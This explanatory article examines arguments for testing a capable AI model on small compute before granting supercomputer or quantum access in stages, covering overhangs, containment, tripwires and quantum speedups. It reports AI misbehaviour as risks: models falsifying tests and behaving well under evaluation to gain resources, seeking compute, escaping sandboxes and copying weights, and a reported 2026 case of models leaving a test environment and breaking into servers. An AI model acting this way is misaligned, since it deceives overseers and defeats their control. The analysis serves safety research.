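# Why some researchers argue against giving a highly capable AI system quantum or high-performance computing before testing is complete

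## What access to large computing resources means for an AI system

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should test a highly capable AI system in a closed environment with limited computing power, and give it access to supercomputers or quantum computers only in stages, as it passes tests. Suppose a laboratory has run a new model on several hundred test tasks, allowing a few dollars of computing for each, and has found nothing worrying. One research group now wants to connect the model to the laboratory's supercomputer, and another wants to let it use a rented quantum processor. The laboratory has to judge whether the results of the small tests will still hold when the model has ten thousand times the resources.

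### Basic terms

AI systems use computing power, or compute, for training and inference. Training fits the model to large amounts of data and is the most compute-intensive part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Inference means running that model, and inference compute is the computing power used to do so. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and processing more tokens takes more compute. A compute budget is the limit on tokens, processor hours, money or running time that a system may use on a task.

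High-performance computing (HPC) means large clusters or supercomputers whose many processors work on one job or many jobs at once. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops uses little computing power. An agent is a model that works in a loop, sometimes for hours. It takes an action with a tool, such as running a program or opening a file, receives the result, and then takes the next action.

Testers usually place an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. Elicitation is their effort to get the model's best performance, for instance with better instructions, more tools or a larger budget. Weak elicitation can leave a capability overhang, which is ability that the system has, or would show at once with more compute or better tools, but that the tests have not revealed. A compute overhang is computing power that is already available,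 so that a system can grow suddenly once someone connects it to that power. The laboratory in the example may have both, since its supercomputer is already running and its tests used small budgets. The proposed remedy is staged access, in which the laboratory grants resources and permissions step by step, and each step depends on a review of evidence from the one before.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer's basic unit, the qubit, can be in a weighted combination of both, and describing n qubits together can take 2ⁿ weights. A quantum algorithm manipulates these weights so that those of wrong answers tend to cancel, and a measurement at the end returns an ordinary string of bits. For some problems this gives a quantum speedup, meaning it takes fewer steps than the best known classical algorithm. An unordered search through a million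 entries, for example, needs on the order of a thousand steps instead of a million. For many other problems, nobody knows of any useful gain. The hardware is also error-prone, so engineers combine many physical qubits, the individual hardware units, into one reliable logical qubit. An article on the threat from quantum computers in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, drawing on Time magazine, reported that machines built from atoms usually need 100 to 1,000 atoms per logical qubit, while a new design from the start-up Oratomic needs about three.

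### Four kinds of access

"Connecting the model to the supercomputer" can mean several things, and a test that covers one of them may miss the others.

The simplest form of access is a larger inference budget for the model itself. With a large budget, an assistant checking a tax return can go beyond a quick reading to recompute every line, compare the result with last year's return and recheck whatever does not match. The weights stay the same, but the model can work for longer and has more chances to correct mistakes. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a task needs more compute the longer it would take a skilled person. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, which are often the ones safety testers most need to know about.

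Many copies of the model can also run in parallel, which speeds up work that can be divided. A manufacturer with a 400-page manual to translate can give one page to each of 400 copies and have the whole text back in minutes. Running more copies also raises the chance of success on tasks that are hard but whose answers are easy to check, because only one attempt needs to succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this is just under 10% with ten attempts and more than 99.99% with a thousand. A laboratory that tried the task ten times would most likely see no success and might conclude that the model lacks the ability. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so real attempts are not fully independent and the true gain is usually smaller than the formula gives.

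A third form of access is permission for the model to write programs, run them on a cluster and receive the output. This gives the model results that it could never work out token by token, such as a detailed simulation of air flow. The model can also use the cluster to train other models. A bakery chain might let an assistant train a small forecasting model on its sales records, so that each shop knows how much bread to bake. Tests of the assistant do not cover the new model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, calls it reasonable to assume that systems which help to train their successors will receive large amounts of compute to do so. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a forum post, lists hardware, along with time and data, among the resources that a system would need to improve itself repeatedly.

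Finally, the model may call a quantum processor as a tool. For example, a chemist at a battery maker might ask an assistant how a new molecule behaves. The assistant writes a quantum program, sends it to the processor, and turns the measured bits into an estimate. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, distinguish this kind of classical agent with access to quantum subroutines from a "quantum agent". The laboratory's decision concerns the classical agent. The processor helps the model only with problems that have a quantum speedup and that the rented machine is large and reliable enough to handle. Castanon (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, drew on public code repositories and a survey of more than 1,600 participants. He finds that quantum software remains difficult to verify at scale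 and that AI-generated contributions can add to reviewers' workload. A laboratory that let a model write its own quantum programs would take on the same reviewing work.

One of these four routes can lead to another. A model with permission to submit jobs might use it to start more copies of itself, if it can reach its own weights, and a model with internet access and a means of payment might rent processors elsewhere. A cap on tokens therefore does little unless the laboratory also controls the other routes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats compute as one of a system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. According to the paper, more affordances may help the system with difficult tasks and give its developer a competitive advantage, but they also widen the range of risks and make the system harder to oversee.

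### Limits on a system and limits on its makers

Most writing about compute and AI risk is about how much computing power governments should let people, firms and other states have, rather than how much an AI system should be given. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is suited to government control because large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be withheld, their computing power can be measured, and very few companies make them. Such controls usually target training. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers training-compute thresholds that would still permit inference on existing AI systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous, and would add monitoring of inference if catastrophically dangerous systems appeared. Those rules would let the laboratory in the example connect its model to the supercomputer as soon as training finished.

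Limits on training can work against limits on use. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to require companies to use all their compute for inference for a time. This would stop them from improving their models but leave far more compute for running the ones they have. For someone worried about an undertested model with access to very large amounts of compute, that increase would make the problem worse.

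The public argument about quantum computers has likewise been about who should own them. Stanford Law School's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a warning from Kop and Wadhwa, who want regulation to keep a combination of quantum computing and AI out of "the wrong hands". The Next Web (2022) replied that some regulation is right but Cold War-style controls are not. Neither side discusses which machines an AI system itself should be allowed to use.

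*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a legal cap, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second, on the rate of computation used to produce models' outputs. In the web edition, an international agency could raise the limit if it judged this safe to a standard roughly equal to provable guarantees. This resembles staged access, but each step would apply to every system in the signatory countries, whereas the laboratory has to judge one model on that model's test results.

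### Who has argued for holding compute back, and who against

Few researchers have directly addressed the laboratory's question. Nobody seems to have published a full case for a policy that combines a sandbox, small budgets, and staged access to supercomputers or quantum machines. The case for restriction has to be pieced together from several literatures whose writers were mostly answering other questions, and researchers have not reached a consensus.

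The plainest argument about ordinary computing is in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), where Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that developers can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer by limiting its computing power and memory. AGI is a system that can handle the usual range of intellectual tasks. They suggest capping its operations per second at the human brain's rate, and cite an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ for that rate. *Keep the Future Human* would allow a rate a thousand times higher, which suggests how unsettled the right limit is. They also consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a system could then carry an offline copy of Wikipedia. The weights of today's large language models alone take up many times that much. Their cap is permanent, with no test that would lift it, and they concede that hardware limits are not enough by themselves.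 Other safeguards would have to prevent the system from gaining ability through better software, altering its own hardware, or buying computing power online.

Sevilla and Moreno come closest to proposing this for quantum computing. In one passage they raise the idea of giving an agent quantum computing only after someone has verified it, but they say it is unclear whether this is possible or whether the agent could be reliably kept away from such machines in the meantime. Other writers supply parts of a procedure. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), an example of an older literature on confining AI, treats the closed environment as a tool for testing rather than a lasting solution. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that evaluation results trigger restrictions on an internal system, such as usage limits and isolated environments. Most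 of its detail concerns which employees may use the system and for what, though a footnote extends the idea to the resources the system itself may have. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that laboratories pause development at certain warning signs of automated AI research unless protective measures, such as confinement, are in place.

Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a model's capability depends partly on the hardware it runs on, so restricting a chip's resources forces either slower output or a switch to a weaker model. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, cutting certain memory resources to one eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. Their throttle would restrict a system already in use when suspicion arises, but the same control could in principle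 be loosened gradually as a system passes tests. The simulations measured speed, so they do not show how much danger a slower model would still pose.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a method for estimating an AI system's risk over time, with a starting estimate based partly on the hardware and inference budget the system receives. The paper treats large resources as appropriate in a field such as healthcare and undesirable where the risks to society outweigh the benefits, and it rejects the idea that compute is unsafe in itself. On this view, a laboratory should consider what the model will use a supercomputer for before considering the machine's size.

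Another objection is that withholding compute also withholds knowledge that defenders need. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that people with the biggest tools and the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts make it more trustworthy. He was discussing cryptography research, not how to test the models. A similar division, though not specifically about compute budgets, appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into another company's servers. In KIRO 7's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment*, Zahra Timsah, who heads an AI governance firm, calls for safeguards before release, as a car has brakes before anyone drives it, while the Cornell computer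 scientist John Thickstun points out that the abilities used in an attack also serve defence.

Commercial pressure encourages early access. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) predicted that the firms which gave their AI systems the widest abilities and permissions would win their markets, and gave the use of AI to develop quantum computing as one example. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says competition may lead companies to hand most of their software research to agents. Both works present this as a danger.

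Supporters of the restrictive view also have difficulty defining when testing is complete. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal to forbid development above a compute threshold without affirmative evidence of safety, acknowledges that AI experts do not at present know how to provide such evidence. A laboratory would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If nobody can write one for a system with access to a supercomputer, a rule of "test first" amounts to a ban of unknown length. Staged access is meant to avoid this by having evaluators decide only whether the evidence from one level of resources supports a move to the next.

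### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on that smaller question varies widely in kind and quality. Theoretical arguments give reasons why a capable system might seek resources or behave differently once it has them, but don't show how often this happens. Quantum complexity theory sets bounds on what a quantum processor could add. Controlled experiments measure how scores change with the compute budget on tasks chosen in advance. Case reports from cryptanalysis and science record what particular models achieved with particular resources, though successes are more likely to be published than failures. Economic models project what might follow if AI systems ran AI research themselves, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Incidents prove that a failure can happen but give little indication of how often it does.

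Current practice is the hardest to observe because companies make these decisions internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally cannot see how developers use their own systems. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the research organisation GovAI, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan and Manning both worked on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic.

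## Theoretical arguments for testing first and granting compute later

Four arguments support testing a model on small resources before connecting it to large ones. Test results obtained with little compute may not predict what the model can do on a supercomputer. Limited hardware may stop a dangerous model from doing much harm. A model with the wrong goals could use extra compute to pursue them further. And a laboratory can grant access later, but it may be unable to undo what a model did with access granted too early. Different writers made these arguments for different purposes, and they partly conflict. For instance, if a supercomputer changes a model's behaviour a great deal, tests on small hardware are safe to run but reveal little about what the model will do on the supercomputer.

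### The overhang argument

Applied to the laboratory's decision, the overhang argument has three premises:

- A test shows what a model does with the resources it has during the test.
- A model may be able to do more with more resources.
- Much larger resources stand ready, and someone can connect the model to them quickly.

Some researchers argue that a harmless result on a small compute budget does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do with a large one.

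Let f(b) be the best result that a model can reach on a set of tasks with compute budget b. f never falls as b grows, because the model could leave the extra compute unused. A test on a small budget therefore gives a lower limit for f on a large one. To set an upper limit, the tester also has to know how fast f rises. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks, and each tenfold increase in budget adds at most 5 percentage points. Ten thousand times the budget is four tenfold increases, so the model will solve at most 40%. A tester who does not know the rate of increase cannot rule out any result between 20% and 100%. How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the curve, which researchers have to measure.

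The idea comes from forecasting, where it applied to all the world's computers. Several AI researchers had made similar predictions that hardware more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that matching software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what would happen if the software took much longer than the hardware.

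Sandberg summarised their answer in a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its makers can afford. They will have few spare machines for more copies, so growth will have to wait for new hardware. If the software comes late, hardware will have improved further, and the makers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would have much more sudden effects than an early one. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same point in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), calling the surplus a "computing overhang". *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, adds the opposite case, in which the software arrives while suitable hardware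 is still expensive and powerful systems stay rare for a time.

In a comment on the AI Impacts blog, a reader describes a kind of overhang that is closer to the laboratory's situation. When inference takes little compute, a single training run can produce an ability that nobody had before, and anyone with the weights can then run many copies of the model. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it can run a great many copies on the day training ends. This kind of overhang can occur without decades of progress in chips.

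Sandberg's own survey found that in many fields the link between better hardware and better AI was weak, though it was real in areas such as chess and computer vision. Better software often brought larger jumps. He also noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He was writing before developers began to build very large neural networks, whose progress has owed much to hardware. Even so, his survey is a reason to expect the benefit of more compute to vary greatly from task to task.

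A critic could also object that the overhang argument would rule out ever granting more compute, because every test has a limited budget and so could never clear a model for a larger one. Staged access partly answers this objection. If the laboratory raises the budget tenfold at a time and tests at every level, it only ever has to extrapolate by a factor of ten, and it can use the results so far to estimate how ability rises with compute. This works well if ability rises smoothly, but badly if the model abruptly gains a dangerous ability between one level and the next. Even then, the laboratory would at least discover the change at ten times the old budget instead of ten thousand times.

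### From one copy to 12,500

A large cluster can multiply the amount of work a model does. For example, a laboratory might run one copy of a model on 8 processors for an hour, see nothing wrong, and then give the model 100,000 processors for a day. With 8 processors each, 12,500 copies could run at once and do 300,000 copy-hours of work in 24 hours. If an hour of one copy's time were worth an hour of a skilled employee's, and an employee works 2,000 hours a year, the laboratory would get 150 years of one employee's work in a day.

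The cluster multiplies anything the copies can do separately, such as reading files, trying out programs or sending messages. It also makes both rare successes and rare harmful events more likely. Suppose a copy does something seriously harmful once every 100,000 hours on average. The one-hour test has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching it. The day on the cluster produces three such events on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one.

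A longer test gives more assurance, but it can still miss a rate that would produce many harmful events on the cluster. If the laboratory watches the model for 1,000 copy-hours and sees no harmful event, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 copy-hours. A rate at that limit would produce about 900 events over 300,000 copy-hours. This calculation assumes that events are independent and that the copies do the same kind of work on the cluster as in the test. The laboratory would face this problem even if extra compute did not make the model more capable.

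Running 12,500 copies on the cluster does not create one system that is 12,500 times as clever. Work whose steps must be done in order gains little. In the example, the longest unbroken chain of work grows from 1 hour to 24, a factor of 24 rather than 300,000. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in parallel computing, gives the limit for jobs that are only partly sequential. If 5% of a job must be done in strict order, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy.

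Sandberg saw the same limit in human research. He judged that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten, because some insights depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. In the same post, though, he treated an AI system's "effective intelligence" as proportional to its hardware, whether the hardware went into speed, greater intellectual power or more copies. These uses of hardware are not equivalent for the laboratory. Copies can easily divide up a search through a million lines of software for security flaws, but not a chemistry project in which each experiment depends on the last. Reviewers who consider only how many processors the model will have would miss this difference.

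The laboratory could also use the extra compute to let a few copies work for longer. Experiments in a later section measure how much that raises scores.

### Limited hardware as a safeguard

Some writers treat limited compute as a safeguard in itself. They reason that large-scale harm takes computing power and that the developer controls how much the system has, so keeping the system below the necessary amount prevents the harm, whatever its goals are. This approach is attractive because nobody yet has a reliable way to check a system's goals.

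In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses limiting an AI system's hardware and data, which he calls "stunting". John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom is not optimistic about stunting, because a system limited too much becomes one more piece of dumb software, while one limited too little may overcome its limits. Restricting data has a similar weakness, since a very capable system given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world.

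A limit on compute is also imprecise, because it restricts every ability at once even though some need less compute than others. A budget too small for a month of drug research may still be ample for writing a convincing fraudulent letter. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes and discussion on the same chapter, discusses whether this unevenness makes stunting easier or harder. One participant answers that a developer could restrict each skill separately, and that a stunted system without knowledge of advanced technology could be a safe start, which the developer would test in many settings and then enlarge. This plan is close to staged access, although it relies mainly on withholding knowledge.

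Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, place such limits within a larger set of safeguards. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of failures lead to an accident, to model a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system. The catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold, one of which is that containment fails. Containment includes "takeoff limits", which stop a system from starting or continuing a takeoff, the process in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. In their model, a takeoff can get past these limits if the system has plenty of hardware available, develops faster hardware, or develops better software. Each of these can happen rapidly or gradually. Withholding a supercomputer directly blocks only the use of plentiful hardware, although it may slow the other two. Barrett and Baum also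 mention an argument that gradual growth in hardware is unlikely, because a system able to get more machines than its designers intended could probably get a large part of the world's machines all at once.

The text first describes containment as failing if either the takeoff limits or the confinement of the resulting system fails, but then restates this as a case in which both fail. The difference matters to a laboratory that combines a sandbox with a compute limit. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one fails is 19%, and the chance that both fail is 1%. The laboratory hopes that containment fails only when both safeguards do. However, the safeguards may not be independent, since a model that gets out of the sandbox may be able to obtain compute elsewhere, in which case one failure causes the other.

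Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set no compute limit in the parts of their containment guidelines that cover container design. They recommend that a container for testing AI support graphics processors and distributed computing, the usual means of running large models. They argue that if a container does not work with the tools researchers need, someone will eventually disable an important protection to get the work done.

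A laboratory could reduce the conflict between safe tests and informative ones by controlling separately how much compute a model has and how far its actions reach. It could run a test with thousands of processors inside a sandbox that has no outside connection, and so learn something about the model's behaviour at scale before giving it any access to the world. But extra compute also gives the model more attempts at breaking out. Babcock and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they examined. They add that disconnecting the machines from the internet does not protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring systems. The laboratory therefore needs to grant large amounts of compute in stages even inside the sandbox.

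### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources. Barrett and Baum give his example of a system whose only goal is to play chess well. Because more computing power allows better chess, the system might try to take over the world's resources, with catastrophic results for people, even if nobody programmed it to want power. The argument assumes that more compute helps with most goals, and that a capable system can work this out and will act on it. If the system's goals also conflict with those of its makers, every increase in compute makes it better at acting against them.

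That last step holds even if the system does not seek resources, because a misaligned model can do more damage with more compute whether or not it asked for more. The stronger claim, that capable systems will actively seek resources, creates a difficulty for staged access. If a model seeks compute and can predict that good test results will bring more of it, it has a reason to behave well during tests whatever it would do later. Babcock and colleagues think an unsafe system would probably try to falsify tests and mislead researchers about its safety, partly to obtain more resources. They propose dividing the container with internal security boundaries so that the model cannot disable the tripwires (detectors that trigger a shutdown) or learn how they work. The laboratory would also have to keep the details of its tests from the model, which becomes harder with each round of review.

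There are several replies to the resource argument. One participant in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion points out that a system might have excellent cognitive abilities without being an agent that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Barrett and Baum cite writers who expect sufficiently intelligent systems to make their own goals safe, for example because cooperation benefits them, and others who think catastrophe is likely unless designers make a dedicated effort to prevent it. Babcock and colleagues do not claim to know whether the argument is true, but they consider it a useful worst case for designing a container even if it is false.

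Another reply is to give the system a goal that extra resources would do little to advance. Bostrom describes a system that values only secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time as rewards. The first gives it 99% of the greatest satisfaction it can have, and each later one gives it 99% of what remains, so two rewards bring it to 99.99%. Such a system has almost nothing to gain from a long effort to acquire a supercomputer. If it believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next reward, and that cooperating keeps the risk below 1%, it does better to cooperate.

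Bostrom warns that even a system with a limited goal might take dangerous precautions to secure its rewards, in case the people who deliver them fall ill, lose power or make a mistake. A limited goal removes the reason to acquire resources endlessly, but the system may still seek a great deal of compute to be nearly certain of achieving that goal. Today's models do not have such precisely specified goals, since developers shape their behaviour through training and cannot directly inspect the result.

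### Access can wait, and some harm is permanent

The laboratory should test the model before granting access, because tests may reveal whether it is dangerous and the laboratory can still grant access later. If it grants access now and the model copies its weights to an outside server or publishes instructions for a weapon, withdrawing access will not retrieve the weights or the instructions. Babcock and colleagues make a related point about building containers early enough, writing that in many predicted scenarios there are no "second chances" once a dangerous system has escaped.

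A simple model shows when this argument holds. Let p be the probability that the model would cause a permanent harm of size H if it received full access now, q the probability that further testing would reveal the danger in time, and D the loss caused by the delay. Leaving aside false alarms, testing first is worthwhile when p × q × H is greater than D. If p is 1% and q is 50%, the laboratory should wait when the possible harm is more than 200 times the loss from delay. If the tests are poor and q is only 5%, the harm has to be more than 2,000 times that loss. If the tests could never detect the danger, q is zero and waiting achieves nothing. Permanence makes H large, but a laboratory that relies on this argument also needs some evidence that its tests work.

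Some critics doubt that the harm would be so hard to stop. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of cutting the system's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who sees this as an ordinary engineering problem because people will change an AI system's algorithms if they dislike its decisions. Clegg's remedy is quick and causes little disruption while the system still runs on the laboratory's own cluster, but it only stops further harm and doesn't undo harm already done. Once copies are running elsewhere, a shutdown also becomes very damaging. One participant in the discussion imagined shutting down all computers and networks, with a global blackout for days and millions of deaths. Kelly added that AI systems had not yet made a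 decision their creators regretted, a claim that is harder to defend after the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

A better objection is that waiting can also do permanent harm. If the model would have helped find a drug a year earlier, some patients will die during the delay. A less careful competitor may take the lead in the meantime, and *Superintelligence 13* notes that stunting and similar methods may only stall a dangerous system until someone else builds one without restrictions. These losses belong in D. They are probably small for a delay of a few weeks and could be very large for one of several years, so the argument supports short delays for good tests much more strongly than open-ended delays.

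### Does withholding compute build the overhang?

The overhang argument can also support the opposite policy. If the danger is a sudden jump from little compute to a lot, holding compute back may make the eventual jump larger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023. The forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes his view that if AGI comes soon, its further growth is more likely to be slow because there will be less of a compute overhang, and that slow growth gives people more time to solve safety problems. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

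Several commenters on the forum post were unconvinced. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers could still greatly increase the compute they use, which looks like a large overhang. Another said Altman probably meant that if the field stopped work for ten years, hardware would improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop might run the resulting system. A third noted that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which would increase the supply of compute that supposedly worried him.

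Altman was writing about when the world should build AGI, but the laboratory has already built its model. For the laboratory, the size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the compute available to it doubles every year. It would then have about 19% more compute after a three-month test, and about a thousand times as much after a ten-year halt. A few months of testing would add very little to the 12,500-fold increase in processors between the test and the cluster in the example above, and the laboratory can divide that increase into as many steps as it likes.

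OpenAI's case for gradual exposure is therefore compatible with staged access, and in some respects supports it. In the same document, OpenAI suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need independent review before training new systems, and may need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for training. OpenAI and supporters of containment disagree mainly about where to learn. OpenAI expects to learn most from real-world use, which a sandbox cannot reproduce, while supporters of containment want to find the worst failures before they can harm anyone outside. Both should be wary of testing a system for a long time with very little compute and then granting full access all at once, since that would create the sudden jump they want to avoid.

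### People as a route to compute

Limiting the model's access to computing may also achieve little if the people who work with it have no such limit. An engineer who can use a supercomputer may ask the model for a program, run it there and paste the output back into the conversation, which lets the model use the supercomputer indirectly. Bostrom makes a related point that any contact with human gatekeepers compromises a system's isolation, because people can be manipulated. The model would not need to manipulate the engineer in this example, because running its programs may simply be the engineer's job.

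The objection shows that an account setting is not enough. The limit still helps, because an engineer who submits ten programs a day runs far fewer than 12,500 copies of the model submitting their own, and can read each one first. The laboratory can tighten the limit by counting every job that runs model-written code against the model's compute budget, whoever submits it. This takes staff time, and Bostrom warns that developers may lose patience with safeguards that repeatedly delay their work.

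### What argument can establish without measurement

None of these arguments includes a measured quantity. Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their fault tree because many were too uncertain. Sandberg described the overhang argument as "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the stronger claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He finds that it relies on growth assumptions without enough support. If he is right, the worst outcomes in Bostrom's book and in Barrett and Baum's fault tree are less likely. The calculation with 300,000 copy-hours is unaffected because it does not involve self-improvement.

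A laboratory cannot infer from a clean test result on a few dollars of compute that its model is safe with ten thousand times as much, whatever one believes about superintelligence. Reasoning alone can establish this, but it cannot show whether the model is dangerous at the larger scale or how large each increase in compute should be. For that, the laboratory needs to know how quickly the model's abilities rise with compute, how often it misbehaves per hour of work, and how reliably the tests detect real problems. For a quantum processor, mathematics can provide part of the answer, because theorists have proved limits on how much faster such a machine can solve certain problems.

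## What quantum computing theory implies for the question

A rented quantum processor could help the laboratory's model a great deal with a few kinds of problem but very little with most others. Sevilla and Moreno examined what such machines mean for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They call their paper exploratory and warn that they may have overlooked key considerations. They reason from three rules of thumb. The first, "quantum speedup", concerns how much faster the machine can be. The second, "quantum obfuscation", is that nobody can efficiently read the machine's state while it runs. The third, "quantum isolation", is that the machine loses part of that state whenever it interacts with the outside world.

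### How large the speedup is

A quantum computer can efficiently do anything an ordinary computer can do efficiently. An ordinary computer can reproduce any quantum calculation, though it may take exponentially longer. Sevilla and Moreno write that the quantum speedup is usually quadratic, so a job of N steps takes about √N steps. For some problems, the speedup over the best known classical method is exponential.

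Grover's algorithm, which searches an unordered list, gives the quadratic gain. It starts with equal weights on all N candidates. Each step flips the sign of the right answer's weight and then reflects all the weights about their average, which makes the right answer's weight slightly larger. After about (π/4)√N steps, a measurement almost certainly returns the right answer. Theorists proved in the 1990s that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of √N steps to search a list without structure, regardless of the hardware.

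Suppose the model is searching for a 40-bit key, which has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. A classical program checks half of them on average, about 550 billion, while Grover's algorithm takes about 820,000 steps. However, each quantum step is slow because the machine has to run the whole check of a candidate as a quantum circuit and correct errors as it goes. If each step takes a million times as long as a classical check, the quantum search takes as long as 820 billion classical checks, which is longer than the average classical search. At a billionth of a second per classical check, an ordinary processor needs about 9 minutes on average and the quantum computer about 14.

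The quantum computer is faster on longer searches, but classical processors are easier to add. For a 60-bit key at the same speeds, one classical processor needs about 18 years, the quantum computer about ten days, and a thousand classical processors less than a week. Dividing a classical search among a thousand processors makes it a thousand times as fast. Dividing Grover's search among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times as fast, because its running time grows with the square root of the number of possibilities each machine has to search. For plain searching, the laboratory would give its model far more power by connecting it to a cluster of 100,000 ordinary processors than by renting it a quantum computer.

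Factoring allows a much larger speedup because the problem has a structure that a quantum computer can use. Shor's algorithm turns it into a search for the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the user picks another number, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. Some starting numbers fail, and the user then picks another. For a number with hundreds of digits, no known classical method finds the pattern's length in a reasonable time. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a vast number of powers in superposition, and interference between them makes a measurement likely to reveal the length.

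In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. No quantum computer capable of this exists yet. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers, but as evidence that it is, they cite about fifty years of failed attempts to find an efficient classical method.

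Simulating molecules is the other standard example. The number of values needed to describe a molecule's electrons exactly can double with each place that an electron might occupy. The number of weights in a quantum computer also doubles with each added qubit, so the computer can imitate the molecule directly. A common test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Both examples belong in a safety review because factoring would break widely used encryption, and accurate chemical simulation can aid harmful designs as well as helpful ones.

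### Getting data in and answers out

A speedup for machine learning would matter more than either, because it could make the model's successors more capable. Sevilla and Moreno mention exponential gains on certain learning tasks but add that caveats may remove their practical value, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms: Read the Fine Print*. One of these algorithms, HHL (named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd), solves systems of linear equations, a calculation used in many learning methods. Under the right conditions, its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations. The weights of 30 qubits can hold a solution with a billion unknowns.

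HHL's exponential speedup depends on demanding conditions. The user has to load the data into a quantum state, and reading a billion numbers one by one to do so would cancel the speedup. The equations also have to be of a suitable type. The answer is itself a quantum state, and measuring it returns just 30 bits, so recovering all billion values would take at least on the order of a billion runs. HHL is therefore useful when the data are quick to prepare and the user wants only a summary of the solution.

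Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge this bottleneck, although they are optimistic about the field. They describe an algorithm for training certain neural networks that would load n training examples once and then make t passes over them, using about n + t × log n operations instead of t × n². With a million examples and a hundred passes, the total falls from 100 trillion operations to about a million, nearly all of them for loading. The algorithm needs a quantum random access memory, which can deliver data in superposition. No large one exists, and they describe how to build one that corrects its own errors and still returns data quickly as an open research question.

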